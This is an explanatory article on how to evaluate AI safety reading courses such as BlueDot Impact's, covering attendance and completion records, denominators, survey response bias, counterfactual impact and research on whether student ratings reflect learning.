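# Evaluating AI safety reading courses: attendance, surveys and career tracking

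## What the courses are and what an evaluation has to show

AI safety reading courses are short programmes in which small groups read a set list of texts about the risks of advanced AI and meet to discuss them with a facilitator. AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. The courses usually take a few hours a week for one to three months, though some organisers now fit the same reading into a few days. Most participants do not yet work in the field, and the organisers hope that some of them will.

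The best-known series of AI safety reading courses began in Cambridge, England, in 2021. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that now runs it, has raised $71 million and trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Its staff and their predecessors have published a fair amount about who attended, how participants rated the readings, what they planned to do next and where some of them work now. Interpreting these figures requires some knowledge of what happens on a course and a few terms from evaluation.

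### From a paper-reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group whose members read and discussed a paper or blog post. It suited almost nobody, because newcomers lacked the background to follow and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. That November Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local branch of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that covered the subject in a sensible order.

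The pilot ran from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, whom the organisers wanted to train as facilitators for later rounds. Ngo and the researcher Evan Hubinger each led five of them for seven weeks. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the next round, that summer, and got more than 250, perhaps partly because so many people were in lockdown. EA Cambridge took 168 participants and found 28 facilitators. For the round that began in January 2022, it received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Later in 2022, the people who had run this course and a sister course on alternative proteins founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses.

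BlueDot's own history lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. The last figure equals the all-time total on the same page, so the earlier ones are probably running totals too. The 400 participants outnumber the 342 offers, but the count may include people on a separate governance track.

### What a participant does

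Applicants in 2022 sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience of AI safety and their career plans. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) describes the course. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The organisers sorted participants into cohorts, discussion groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning and safety. Each week the members did the core readings, picked one of two exercises and met their facilitator for an hour and a half. By Ngo's estimates, the readings for the week on misaligned goals take just under two hours. They start with a catalogue of AI systems that exploited badly written objectives and include a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. After the last week of reading, participants had several weeks for a project of their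 choice, which they presented at a final session.

Later courses have kept this outline and added more structure. BlueDot Impact's March 2024 session plan opens with an icebreaker, covers the technical topics, then has a session on contributing to the field and ends with four sessions on projects. Its August 2026 guide for facilitators describes a fairly disciplined meeting. The facilitator sends a reminder two days beforehand, and participants put their notes and open questions into a shared document. They begin the call by commenting on each other's notes, and later work on exercises in breakout rooms while the facilitator moves between them. The facilitator who wrote the guide used to let unprepared people sit in as silent listeners, but found that this disrupted the session and now asks them to reschedule. Where a facilitator applies that rule, an attendance record also provides some,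 though weak, evidence that people did the reading.

As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact offers four courses of this kind, each taking 25 to 40 hours. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours, over either five weeks or five consecutive days. Each week (or day) consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight peers. The units begin with the race to build AGI and end with participants making a plan to contribute, which they can choose to write up on one page. Those who want to specialise can go on to *Technical AI Safety* (30 hours) or *Frontier AI Governance* (40 hours). The fourth course is on biosecurity. The total of 10,000 covers all four subjects, so the number of people who have taken an AI safety course must be somewhat lower. The total is also imprecise, since the *AGI Strategy* page lists both "10,000+ alumni" and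 12,000 people trained.

The project is now its own course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* takes 25 hours, with a one-hour check-in each week and a published write-up at the end. People apply for it separately, and graduates of the technical course get priority. A completion rate for the sprint would cover only people who had chosen to do a project, so it would not be comparable with a project completion rate from 2024, which covered everyone who had started the reading course.

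Other groups run their own versions. Anyone can teach BlueDot's curricula without asking permission (Landes, *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses*, 2026). AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* is one such version, for 10 to 12 people who meet in person on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches its own eight-week curriculum with no work outside the weekly meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). A good result for one format may not carry over to another.

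### What the organisers are trying to do

BlueDot's founders announced it in 2022 with the aim of increasing the number of people who work on pressing problems "in an informed way". They thought many people had the skills and the interest but needed support to move into a new career. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, breaks the aim into motivation, skills and context. Jones thought participants picked up context, meaning knowledge of the field, very well, but rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on motivation and on skills such as critical thinking, clear writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones.

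The courses have become more ambitious since Ngo's curriculum, and participants now get more help. BlueDot describes itself as running a talent pipeline. Its staff look for promising people during a course, introduce them to hiring managers and heads of fellowships, and make grants, some large enough to let a person leave a job. This may well be a better way of getting people into the field, but it makes the reading course harder to evaluate, because someone who changes career in 2026 may have done so because of the readings, an introduction, a $50,000 grant or all three.

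### From enrolment to useful work

For a course to do what its organisers want, a person has to enrol, turn up, learn something, change plans because of it, move into a different job or research project, and do work there that makes AI safer. Broadly, each step is easier to measure than the next.

Organisers can count enrolments from a database and attendance from video call logins. To measure learning, they need a test or a piece of marked work, unless they simply ask people whether they learned anything. Plans are known mainly to the participant, and applicants who want a place have a reason to sound more committed than they are. Many people list their jobs on LinkedIn, but a career move may come years after the course, when many other things have also influenced it. Jones argues that even with perfect information about graduates and about BlueDot's part in their success, the results would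 come in slowly, because many people need further training before they can contribute much.

Useful work is the hardest outcome to assess because experts disagree about what counts. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a commenter from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. People in the field still seriously disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous. An alumnus who spent three years improving the technique would count as a success in any tally of jobs, even if the work had made AI more dangerous.

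People also leave the sequence in ways that need not be failures. One participant in 2021 told the organisers that, after five years of toying with the idea, the course had made it clear that a career strictly in AI safety was not for them. Learning this probably saved the participant some time, but it would add nothing to a later count of alumni in the field.

### One hundred invented participants

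Suppose that 100 people take a course and that two years later 30 of them work on AI safety. The organisers can truthfully report that 30% of participants entered the field. Suppose also that 25 of those 30 would have got there anyway, through friends, other reading or a job advertisement. The course then added five people. Those five are its *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course:

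30% − 25% = 5 percentage points.

The 25 are on the course because of *self-selection*, meaning that people who already lean towards AI safety are the ones who apply. Jamie Bernardi, a BlueDot co-founder who used to run the course, pointed out in 2024 that because participants are already interested in the subject, an organiser never learns which of their later steps the course caused. BlueDot's best-known result, that 37% of the people it admitted in 2022 were working on AI safety two years later, corresponds to the 30 in this example. Nobody can observe the 25 directly, so evaluators usually estimate that number by following a *comparison group* of similar people who did not take the course. Thomas-Walters found that none of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including BlueDot, had published one.

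Ignoring the 25 people who would have entered AI safety anyway can put courses in the wrong order. A second course might also take 100 people but recruit them from further afield, so that only 12 end up in AI safety, including two who would have done so anyway. That is 12% of participants, compared with 30% for the first course, but the second course added ten people to the field rather than five. If the first course costs £400 a head, or £40,000 in total, a funder pays about £1,300 for each alumnus in the field but £8,000 for each person the course brought in.

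Five may be too low, because the course may have brought some of the 25 into the field sooner. If ten of them started a year early, the field gained ten person-years of work, compared with fifty from the five newcomers if each stays for a decade. Five may also be too high. Thomas-Walters points out that the field grows only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the role. If two of the five took jobs that equally able applicants would otherwise have had, the course added three people to the field and only changed who held the other two jobs.

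All of this assumes that the organisers know the 30 and that everyone agrees on the *denominator*, the number to divide it by. Say that the organisers offered 150 places, that 50 people declined and never entered the field, and that 60 of the 100 who started met the attendance requirement. Of the 30 who now work in AI safety, 27 are among those 60. Then 20% of those offered a place work in the field, as do 30% of those who started and 45% of those who finished, and each figure is correct. BlueDot states on its home page that 25% of "graduates" find impactful roles within six months, which presumably leaves out anyone who dropped out. Thomas-Walters complains that BlueDot gives neither a denominator for this figure nor a definition of an impactful role.

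A survey's *response rate* is the share of people asked who reply. Suppose the organisers write to all 100 and 50 reply. People with good news are more likely to reply, so the 50 include 24 of the 30 who work in AI safety but only 26 of the other 70. The survey then finds that 48% of respondents work in AI safety, compared with 30% of everyone asked. A reader who knows the response rate can at least work out how far the true figure might be from 48%.

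### Improving a course and paying for one

How much these problems matter depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone who runs a course wants to know what to change before the next round. Jones says the June 2024 retrospective is "primarily to learn how we can improve the course" and does not focus on quantifying its impact. BlueDot Impact's *AI alignment March 2024 retro* is likewise "primarily written for ourselves", though BlueDot hoped it would also help applicants, future staff and people running local versions.

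Rough measures are often enough for that purpose. Jones assumes that more accepted participants, higher ratings for the readings, better attendance, a greater sense of having understood, and more and better projects are good signs, other things being equal. The staff could start rewriting one session without knowing how many participants would have entered the field anyway, because its readings got lower ratings than the rest and they also thought its learning objectives were unclear.

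A funder does need to know that, or at least have a defensible guess, because the money could go to a different programme or to research. Some funders may have better evidence than the public. The MATS commenter reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has carried out several detailed internal investigations of that fellowship and never released them. The commenter expects that it did the same for its other large grantees.

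Problems arise when figures collected for the first purpose are used for the second. Jones's assumption of "all else held equal" is reasonable from one round to the next if the same sort of people keep applying. But an organiser could also raise attendance, project quality and the share of alumni in the field by admitting only people who had already decided to work on AI safety, whose careers the course is least likely to change.

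## Attendance and completion records

Published attendance and completion rates for AI safety reading courses mostly lie between 45% and 75%. These rates are hard to compare because the organisers counted different things among different groups, and some of the figures are based on guesswork.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

In the summer 2021 round, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which meant missing no more than one of the seven. Attendance varied widely between cohorts, with a few dwindling to nothing while others thrived. The organisers' account lists 268 applicants in one place and 258 in another, which does not affect the 71% but suggests fairly informal record-keeping.

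There is no attendance figure for 2022. Facilitators could report who attended in a form after each session, but they usually didn't, and the organisers later admitted they could only guess at attendance. BlueDot Impact still had no tracking at the start of 2023, but by the end of that year it had built a video-call system that logged each participant.

March 2024 was therefore the first alignment round with proper records. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that 74% of participants attended the last of the seven learning sessions, against an estimated 44% in the spring 2023 round. The 44% comes from a period without tracking, so it is hard to know how much to make of the 30-percentage-point rise. The figure for BlueDot's October 2023 pandemics course, which did have proper records, was 62%.

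In June 2024, Jones found that 67% of participants attended session 8, "down from 71% in March". The 71% doesn't match the earlier March figures, which were 74% for the last learning session and 54% for session 8, the first project session. BlueDot may have recounted or changed who it counted as a participant, but neither retrospective explains the difference. Attendance fell by either four or seven points from March to June, depending on whether the March figure was 71% or 74%.

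Jones thinks the difference probably came from an extra week that BlueDot Impact had added to cover robustness, unlearning and control. The extra week may explain part of it, but attendance in March fell by only one point between sessions 6 and 7, so another week at that rate would have lowered it by about a point. A slightly different intake could easily explain the rest. Jones also describes attendance in the two rounds as "fairly similar", which seems the safer reading.

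BlueDot Impact does not seem to have published session-by-session attendance for its 2025 and 2026 rounds. Readers cannot calculate a completion rate from its running totals without knowing how many people started.

### Six rates from one round

Someone could quote at least six different figures as the attendance or retention of the March 2024 round alone. Three come from the curriculum retrospective. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports how many people reached the opening icebreaker. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports the drop-out rate and the share who missed at most one session.

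| Measure, March 2024 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reached the icebreaker (of those who confirmed their place) | 93% |
| Did not drop out | 83% |
| Attended the last learning session | 74% |
| Attended the first project session | 54% |
| Attended the last project session | 39% |
| Missed at most one scheduled session | 30% |

The drop-out rate was 17%, but only 39% of participants came to the last session. If both figures cover the same people, more than half of those still enrolled were absent. The drop-out rate evidently counted only people who left formally or whom BlueDot removed. The 30% probably understates attendance, because Jones counted an absence whenever someone missed their own cohort's session, even if they made it up with another cohort that week. BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch cohorts during the round, and a person who switched twice and never missed a week would not be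 included in the 30%.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between rounds. Suppose that 100 people start an eight-session course and 70 attend session 8. If the other 30 left after the first week, then 70% attended at least three quarters of the sessions. If those 30 left after session 6, everyone did. And if nobody left, but each person had a 70% chance of turning up to any given session, the share who attended at least six of the eight would be

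28 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3² + 8 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3 + 0.7⁸ ≈ 55%.

Attendance at session 8 is the same in all three cases. So attendance in 2021, when 71% of participants attended three quarters of the discussions, may have been better or worse than in June 2024, when 67% came to session 8.

Whether someone "completed" a course also depends on the organiser's rule. In March 2024 BlueDot gave certificates to people who attended almost all the learning sessions, and to those who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. It settled these criteria late in the course. BlueDot Impact's five-day *AI Governance Fast-Track* required all five discussions and the independent work. Someone who attended four of the five discussions would not complete it, although 80% attendance would comfortably meet the 2021 threshold.

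### The German courses and the denominator

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of measure. AIS Collab Germany, which runs introductory discussion groups for students and professionals, has published enough data on two rounds to illustrate this. It accepted almost everyone who applied, but many of those accepted never came to a session. It calls people "active" if they attended at least once.

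| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Admitted | nearly all | 82 |
| Active | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completions as a share of applicants (winter) or people admitted (summer) | 25% | 46% |
| Completions as a share of active participants | 48% | 63% |

The two completion rates for each round are linked by the share of people who turned up at all:

completions ÷ places = (active ÷ places) × (completions ÷ active)

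Winter 2023: 53% × 48% ≈ 25%

Summer 2024: 73% × 63% ≈ 46%

The completion rate by the stricter measure nearly doubled between the rounds. About half of the improvement came from fewer no-shows and about half from a larger share of active participants finishing. An organiser would want to separate no-shows from dropouts because they call for different remedies. No-shows suggest a problem with the application process or the timetable, whereas people who come once and then stop may not have liked the course.

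AIS Collab Germany does not define a "successful" completion, but its attendance figures suggest the requirement was fairly loose. In summer 2024, weekly attendance started at about 78%, fell to about 38% in weeks six and seven, and ended around 48%. If those are percentages of the 60 active participants, about 23 people attended in each of weeks six and seven, but 38 completed the course. Either people could miss several sessions and still pass, or the organisers calculated the attendance rates from a different total.

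In 2025 AI Safety Collab, the international programme that organises courses with local groups, advertised a "63% completion rate" from "previous iterations" without giving a denominator. The figure matches the summer 2024 round in Germany, where 38 of 60 active participants completed the course. If it comes from that round, it is the highest of the four rates in the table. Across both German rounds, 68 people completed the course, which is 55% of the 123 active participants and 34% of the roughly 200 people with places.

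The German group's report also covers a spring 2025 intake, which was by then international. Of 372 applicants, 312 were accepted and 236 were "active", meaning that the organisers had assigned them to a group, whether or not they ever came. The report nevertheless compares this 76% of accepted applicants with the 73% of summer 2024 and calls it an improvement. It leaves the spaces for attendance and completion blank.

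### Professionals, undergraduates and high-school students

Jones broke down the March 2024 records by career stage. On average, professionals attended 7.6 sessions and missed 1.8, undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2, and high-school students attended 4.5 and missed 3.4. The course had 11 sessions, or 12 with the icebreaker. These figures do not add up to the total because Jones stopped counting absences once a person dropped out.

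A good part of the attendance gap between professionals and undergraduates comes from people who never started. Among people who came at least once, professionals averaged 8.5 sessions and undergraduates 7.6, so the gap is 0.9 sessions rather than 1.7. Comparing these averages with the overall ones implies that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never came.

The difference in absences may also be smaller than it looks. Undergraduates made a disproportionate number of the switching requests that staff handled by hand, and sessions made up with another cohort still counted as absences.

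Jones offers three theories. Professionals mostly work standard hours, while undergraduates' timetables change from term to term and week to week. Professionals who sign up for an online course may be more serious about it than the average undergraduate who does. And people with more work experience may be better at keeping appointments. Jones did not test these theories against each other, though BlueDot had seen similar problems with undergraduates on its pandemics course.

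BlueDot set a very high bar for the small group of high-school students and tried to select for commitment. A couple did well and submitted reasonable projects. Still, if the organisers could not identify commitment from the applications, written answers are probably a poor guide to who will turn up.

BlueDot planned to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates in the June round, which alone could have changed the overall attendance rate. A fair comparison of the two rounds would need separate attendance rates for each group, but BlueDot has not published the June figures by group.

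### What happens when a cohort shrinks

Attendance also affects the people who do turn up. One participant in March 2024 complained that their cohort had only two or three regulars. Another told BlueDot Impact in an interview during the June round that they were disappointed when switches and drop-outs shrank their cohort. Most interviewees said that learning in a group helped keep them going, so a shrinking cohort may well keep shrinking.

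BlueDot disbands poorly attended cohorts and moves their members to other cohorts. It reviews past and expected attendance, aims for at most eight or nine people in a cohort, and had automated part of the process by March 2024. The members who move get a livelier discussion, but they may lose a facilitator they like and a meeting time that suited them. Jones reports that some participants and facilitators found this frustrating in June. In one case BlueDot gave a cohort little warning and no chance to carry on, which Jones thinks was probably a mistake.

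Disbanding poorly attended cohorts makes the records harder to interpret. Average attendance across the surviving cohorts would rise after each closure, because the worst-attended groups would no longer be counted. BlueDot reports percentages of participants, which avoids this problem, but those percentages don't distinguish people who left because they couldn't make the new time from people who lost interest. Disbanding may also raise completion, if people who would have quit a group of three stay in a group of seven.

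A related problem is that in March 2024 BlueDot began automatically removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. If 70 of 100 participants attend a session and the organisers have removed 17 of the absentees, attendance is 70% of everyone who started but 84% of those still enrolled. BlueDot does not state in its retrospectives which base it uses. A bug in the automation also removed some people wrongly, and Jones found no clear sign that the automation had reduced absences.

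Moving people between cohorts seems to have reduced attendance most between the learning and project phases. In March BlueDot reshuffled the cohorts at that point so that people with similar projects could work together, and attendance fell from 74% to 54% in a week. One facilitator thought that the bonds within the old cohorts would have kept people more involved. In June BlueDot kept the cohorts together, and Jones found that attendance dropped considerably less. Reshuffling is a plausible cause of the larger drop in March, but BlueDot also introduced project templates, weekly goals and examples of good projects in June, so we cannot tell from the two rounds how much each change helped. Attendance is also a weaker guide to participation in this phase, because several people in March worked on their projects and met their facilitator one to one instead of coming to the group session.

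### Online courses, tutorials and a refundable deposit

Whether 74% is a good result depends on what one expects. Jones cites completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week ones, with signs that these rates fell between 2012 and 2019. Attendance at university tutorials is usually about 30% to 60%.

The comparison with online courses is too favourable to BlueDot. People can usually join an open online course in a minute or so, and many only want to browse. BlueDot's participants had written an application, passed a selection process and told the organisers when they were free, and a small group was expecting them each week. The figures also measure different things, because completing an online course generally means working through all of it, whereas the 74% is attendance at one session.

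The German winter round is a fairer comparison with open-enrolment courses because it accepted nearly everyone who applied. Its completion rate was 25% of applicants, still well above 15%, although applicants had to fill in a form and the organisers set their own standard for completion. Small facilitated groups probably retain people better than videos watched alone, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than a comparison of 74% with 2–15% would suggest.

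The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), an Australian programme, had a higher completion rate than any of the reading courses. It taught technical AI safety skills in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 weeks from March to May 2025. TARA selected 21 of its 46 applicants, and 19 of the 21 (90%) completed the programme. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, and those who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project got 165 dollars back.

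The deposit may have helped, since people dislike losing money and so had a reason to come on a Saturday when they would rather not. But TARA differed from an online reading course in many other ways that could also explain its completion rate. Participants met in person for a full day each week and programmed in pairs, so an absence was obvious and inconvenienced someone else. They also had a teaching assistant and a practical skill to gain. The deposit may have worked mainly before the course began, by putting off applicants who doubted that they would finish. That would raise the completion rate without making anyone more persistent.

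The completion rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 21 people. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, runs from 70% to 99%. TARA had no earlier round without a deposit to compare with. To isolate the deposit's effect, an organiser could admit people first and then ask a randomly chosen half of them for a deposit.

On average, people who completed TARA estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of finishing the same curriculum alone. This is some evidence that the structure helped, though it is a guess by people who had just succeeded with that structure. A deposit could also deter people from joining, which a completion rate would not show. When BlueDot considered charging fees, several potentially strong participants, especially students and civil servants, told staff that the cost would stop them from taking part.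 A refundable deposit is easier to accept than a fee, but it might still deter some of the same people.

### Why people keep coming

The attendance records are reasonable evidence that the format works. In both 2024 rounds, about two thirds to three quarters of participants were still attending after seven or eight sessions of a voluntary course. This is more impressive because almost all of the participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in June were already very busy.

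Participants continued for various reasons. Some wanted to move into AI safety. Some felt committed to their cohort, or to the BlueDot staff who had evidently put a lot of work into the course. Others had misunderstood what the course was about and stayed because they found it interesting. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out to take part, but none replied, so much less is known about why people leave. Attendance also doesn't measure learning, since someone who comes every week out of loyalty to the group may learn a lot or very little.

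The most promising people do not necessarily attend the most. In March 2024, 28% of the applicants whom BlueDot had rated most highly missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others. Jones suspects that the top-rated applicants' greater enthusiasm was offset by their busier jobs. BlueDot could now match its 2024 login records to alumni's careers to examine whether people who attend more are more likely to work on AI safety later. It cannot do this for the 2022 participants, whose careers it has followed most closely, because nobody reliably recorded their attendance.

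## Participant ratings, self-reported learning and assessed work

People who answer surveys about AI safety reading courses mostly rate them highly. Organisers have used these ratings to find weak readings and exercises. However, many participants never reply, and research on university teaching gives good reason to doubt that people can tell how much they have learned. Projects are better evidence of learning because someone other than the participant judges them. BlueDot's project results improved a lot in 2024, but BlueDot changed so much at once that the cause is unclear.

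### The ratings

After the summer 2021 round, EA Cambridge asked participants to rate each part of the course out of 10. Of the 168 participants, 83 replied. The *promoter score* is their average answer to the question of how likely they were to recommend the course to a friend or colleague interested in AI safety. The standard deviation measures how much answers varied.

| Summer 2021 | Average (out of 10) | Standard deviation |
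|---|---|---|
| Promoter score | 8.51 | 1.30 |
| Facilitators | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Projects | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

The promoter score is higher than the rating for any single part of the course. Perhaps the course as a whole was better than its parts, but people may also have recommended it because there were few other structured introductions to AI safety in 2021.

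Project ratings varied the most. Most of the negative ones came from people who had not completed a project, so the average of 6.55 mixes ratings from people who finished with ratings from people who ran out of time or never began. Separate averages for the two groups would tell an organiser more.

AIS Collab Germany asked similar questions but got far fewer replies.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
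|---|---|---|
| Replies | about 18 of 63 | about 8 of 60 |
| Promoter score (out of 10) | 7.8 | 7 |
| Sense of community (out of 10) | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Facilitators (out of 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Value of the sessions (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4 |
| Depth of the material (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4 |

The fall in the promoter score means very little because there were only eight respondents. One person answering 1 instead of 8 would lower the average by 0.9, more than the difference between the rounds.

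BlueDot Impact collects ratings for each reading on the website that hosts its course materials. Jones reports that in March 2024 the core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings, and all materials averaged 4.27 across 8,400. This implies that the optional materials averaged about 4.1, even though the people who rated them had chosen to read them. Core videos averaged 4.5, slightly above the 4.3 average for core materials in general.

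Each of the 6,118 ratings is for a single reading, so a keen participant might have contributed dozens and someone who left in the second week only a few. Ratings for the later weeks come mostly from people who liked the course enough to stay, so a reading may score higher in week seven than it would have in week one.

### Finding the weak parts of a course

Ratings are most useful for comparing parts of the same course, because mostly the same people rate each part. In 2021 the exercises scored nearly two points below the readings. Participants' comments suggested this was because facilitators rarely asked about the exercises, so many people didn't do them.

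By March 2024 BlueDot had built some of the exercises into the discussions. Each participant researched a topic in advance, explained it to another member of the cohort and then discussed it with the group. Participants often named these activities among their favourites. EA Cambridge and BlueDot did not ask the same question in both years, so it is unclear how much the exercises improved. Still, the organisers learned from the low rating that there was a problem they could fix.

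The lowest-rated materials in March 2024, both averaging 3.7, were an article about the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. BlueDot removed the article and publicly asked for better versions of the introduction. Ratings can sensibly guide decisions like these even if they don't measure learning.

In June, session 2 was the only session whose readings averaged 4 or less. It introduces the problem of AI alignment, roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some facilitators also told BlueDot that the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed, and blamed session 2 in particular. Participants' ratings probably would not have revealed this problem, because participants who don't realise the course is meant to focus on catastrophic risks won't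 mark it down for explaining them badly.

Participants can also disagree sharply about a session with a high average rating. The June session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest-rated readings, yet participants complained about it more than about any other week, and several found the material very hard. Suppose that 85 out of 100 people give a session 5 and the 15 who got lost give it 2. The average is 4.55, higher than if everyone had given it 4. If those 15 give up halfway through the readings and submit no rating, the average is 5. An organiser who looked only at averages would see no reason to change the session, but several participants wanted BlueDot to spread it over two weeks.

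In March, almost all the very low ratings came from people who found a reading too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers. Jones concluded that the level was about right and that BlueDot did not need to split the course by technical skill. This seems reasonable because there were few such ratings, but the split would also be even if the course were pitched halfway between beginners and experts and suited neither group.

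### The people who did not reply

About half of the 2021 participants did not fill in the survey. If the 85 who were silent would have given the course 5 on average, the promoter score for everyone would have been

(83 × 8.51 + 85 × 5) ÷ 168 ≈ 6.7.

The rating of 5 assumed for non-respondents is a guess and may be too low. About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so at least 37 regular attenders did not reply, and they presumably liked the course enough to keep coming. If those 37 had answered 8 and the other 48 non-respondents had answered 5, the average would be 7.4. It would be 4.7 if every non-respondent had answered 1, and 9.3 if they had all answered 10. A conventional margin of error for the 8.51 is only about 0.3 either way, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that unhappy people are less likely to reply.

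The same calculation for the German course in summer 2024 gives a range of 1.8 to 9.6. AIS Collab Germany calls its response rates "moderate" and its results indicative rather than definitive, but even this overstates what a survey of eight people can show.

BlueDot took more care in March 2024, sending its end-of-course survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out, and following up with a reminder. Jones does not state how many replied. In 63% of responses, people named the resources and exercises among the most valuable things about the course, and in 50% they named the group discussions. Only 2% complained about poor attendance in their cohort, but the questions were open-ended, so others may have minded without mentioning it. Those who minded most may also have left the course and ignored the survey.

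Harvard's (2025) student evaluation of its autumn course on AI alignment and safety offers a model for reporting. It lists the number of answers to each question, how many people chose each option and the department's average. Of the 65 students, 44 responded, but only 35 rated the course overall and only 12 rated the small-group sections. The average overall rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. If the 30 students who did not rate the course would have given it an average of 3, its score would fall to about 3.8, below the department's average. But non-response presumably affects the department's average too, so comparing the two published figures is fairer than this calculation suggests. BlueDot already has the data to publish all of this except the benchmark.

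All 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars answered its anonymous final survey. Thomas Woodside managed the ten-week summer programme, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, ran in 2022 for mostly undergraduate students. Participants received a stipend of about $4,500, and to get their final payment, graduates had to confirm on a second form, under their own names, that they had completed the survey. A student could have lied on that form, but the organisers would have noticed if there were fewer than 63 anonymous replies.

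This method removes non-response among graduates without making them give their names, but it did not reach the 41 students who dropped out. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. That is 70% of graduates but only 42% of the 104 people who graduated or dropped out, and the dropouts' views are unknown.

A free reading course has no stipend to withhold, but its organisers could make a certificate or the return of a deposit conditional on completing the survey. For dropouts, they could instead pick 20 non-respondents at random and phone them until most had answered. The organisers would learn more about the half who hadn't responded from these 20 people than from another 20 volunteers.

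### Whether people know how much they have learned

If every participant replied, the ratings would accurately show how much they liked the course, but that may have little to do with how much they learned.

Universities have studied this question for decades, because many of them use student ratings to judge their teachers. In the best design, several teachers teach the same course to separate groups, every group takes the same exam, and researchers compare each group's average rating of its teacher with its average mark. Ideally the researchers assign students to groups at random, but they rarely can. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and marks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many universities have relied on that result since.

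The figure seems much too high. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, showed that the strongest correlations came from very small studies. With only five groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Correlations from such small samples also vary widely. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology, each with five groups, found correlations of +0.89 and −0.80. Adjusting for the effect of small studies reduced the correlation to 0.27 in Cohen's data and to 0.06 in a 2009 collection of studies. Uttl and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which covered all the studies they could find, showed no significant relationship.

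These studies compare teachers who follow the same syllabus, much as facilitators on a reading course do. BlueDot should therefore be wary of assuming that cohorts learn most from the facilitators they rate highest. The results are less relevant to choosing between two readings, since none of the studies varied the reading list.

In some experiments, students who learned more felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students on large introductory physics courses at Harvard to either a lecture from an experienced and highly rated instructor or active instruction, in which students work on problems in class instead of mainly listening. Both groups covered the same content with the same handouts. The active group learned more but reported learning less. According to The Hechinger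 Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the lecture students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester with the same outcome, and almost 150 students took part.

A likely explanation is that people mistake the ease of following a clear lecture for understanding. Students who struggle with a problem notice what they don't yet know. An organiser who chose materials by their ratings, and so replaced every difficult paper with a popular video, might therefore raise the ratings while participants learned less. Participants in March 2024 praised the videos for being accessible, though those videos may well have taught them more than a paper would have.

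The effect does not always run in this direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which students tried both formats and felt they had learned more from the active one. Those students had completed at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning than the Harvard undergraduates. Many people on AI safety courses are professionals or graduates and might resemble them. In a smaller experiment, Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to take part in a psychology experiment and analyse their own data or to analyse a ready-made dataset. The first group showed more knowledge and confidence, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Only 39 students completed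 the evaluation, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

A larger survey without random assignment had results more like Harvard's. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The two groups of students may have differed in other ways. Still, reading courses consist largely of group activity, so their participants could be underestimating what they learn rather than exaggerating it.

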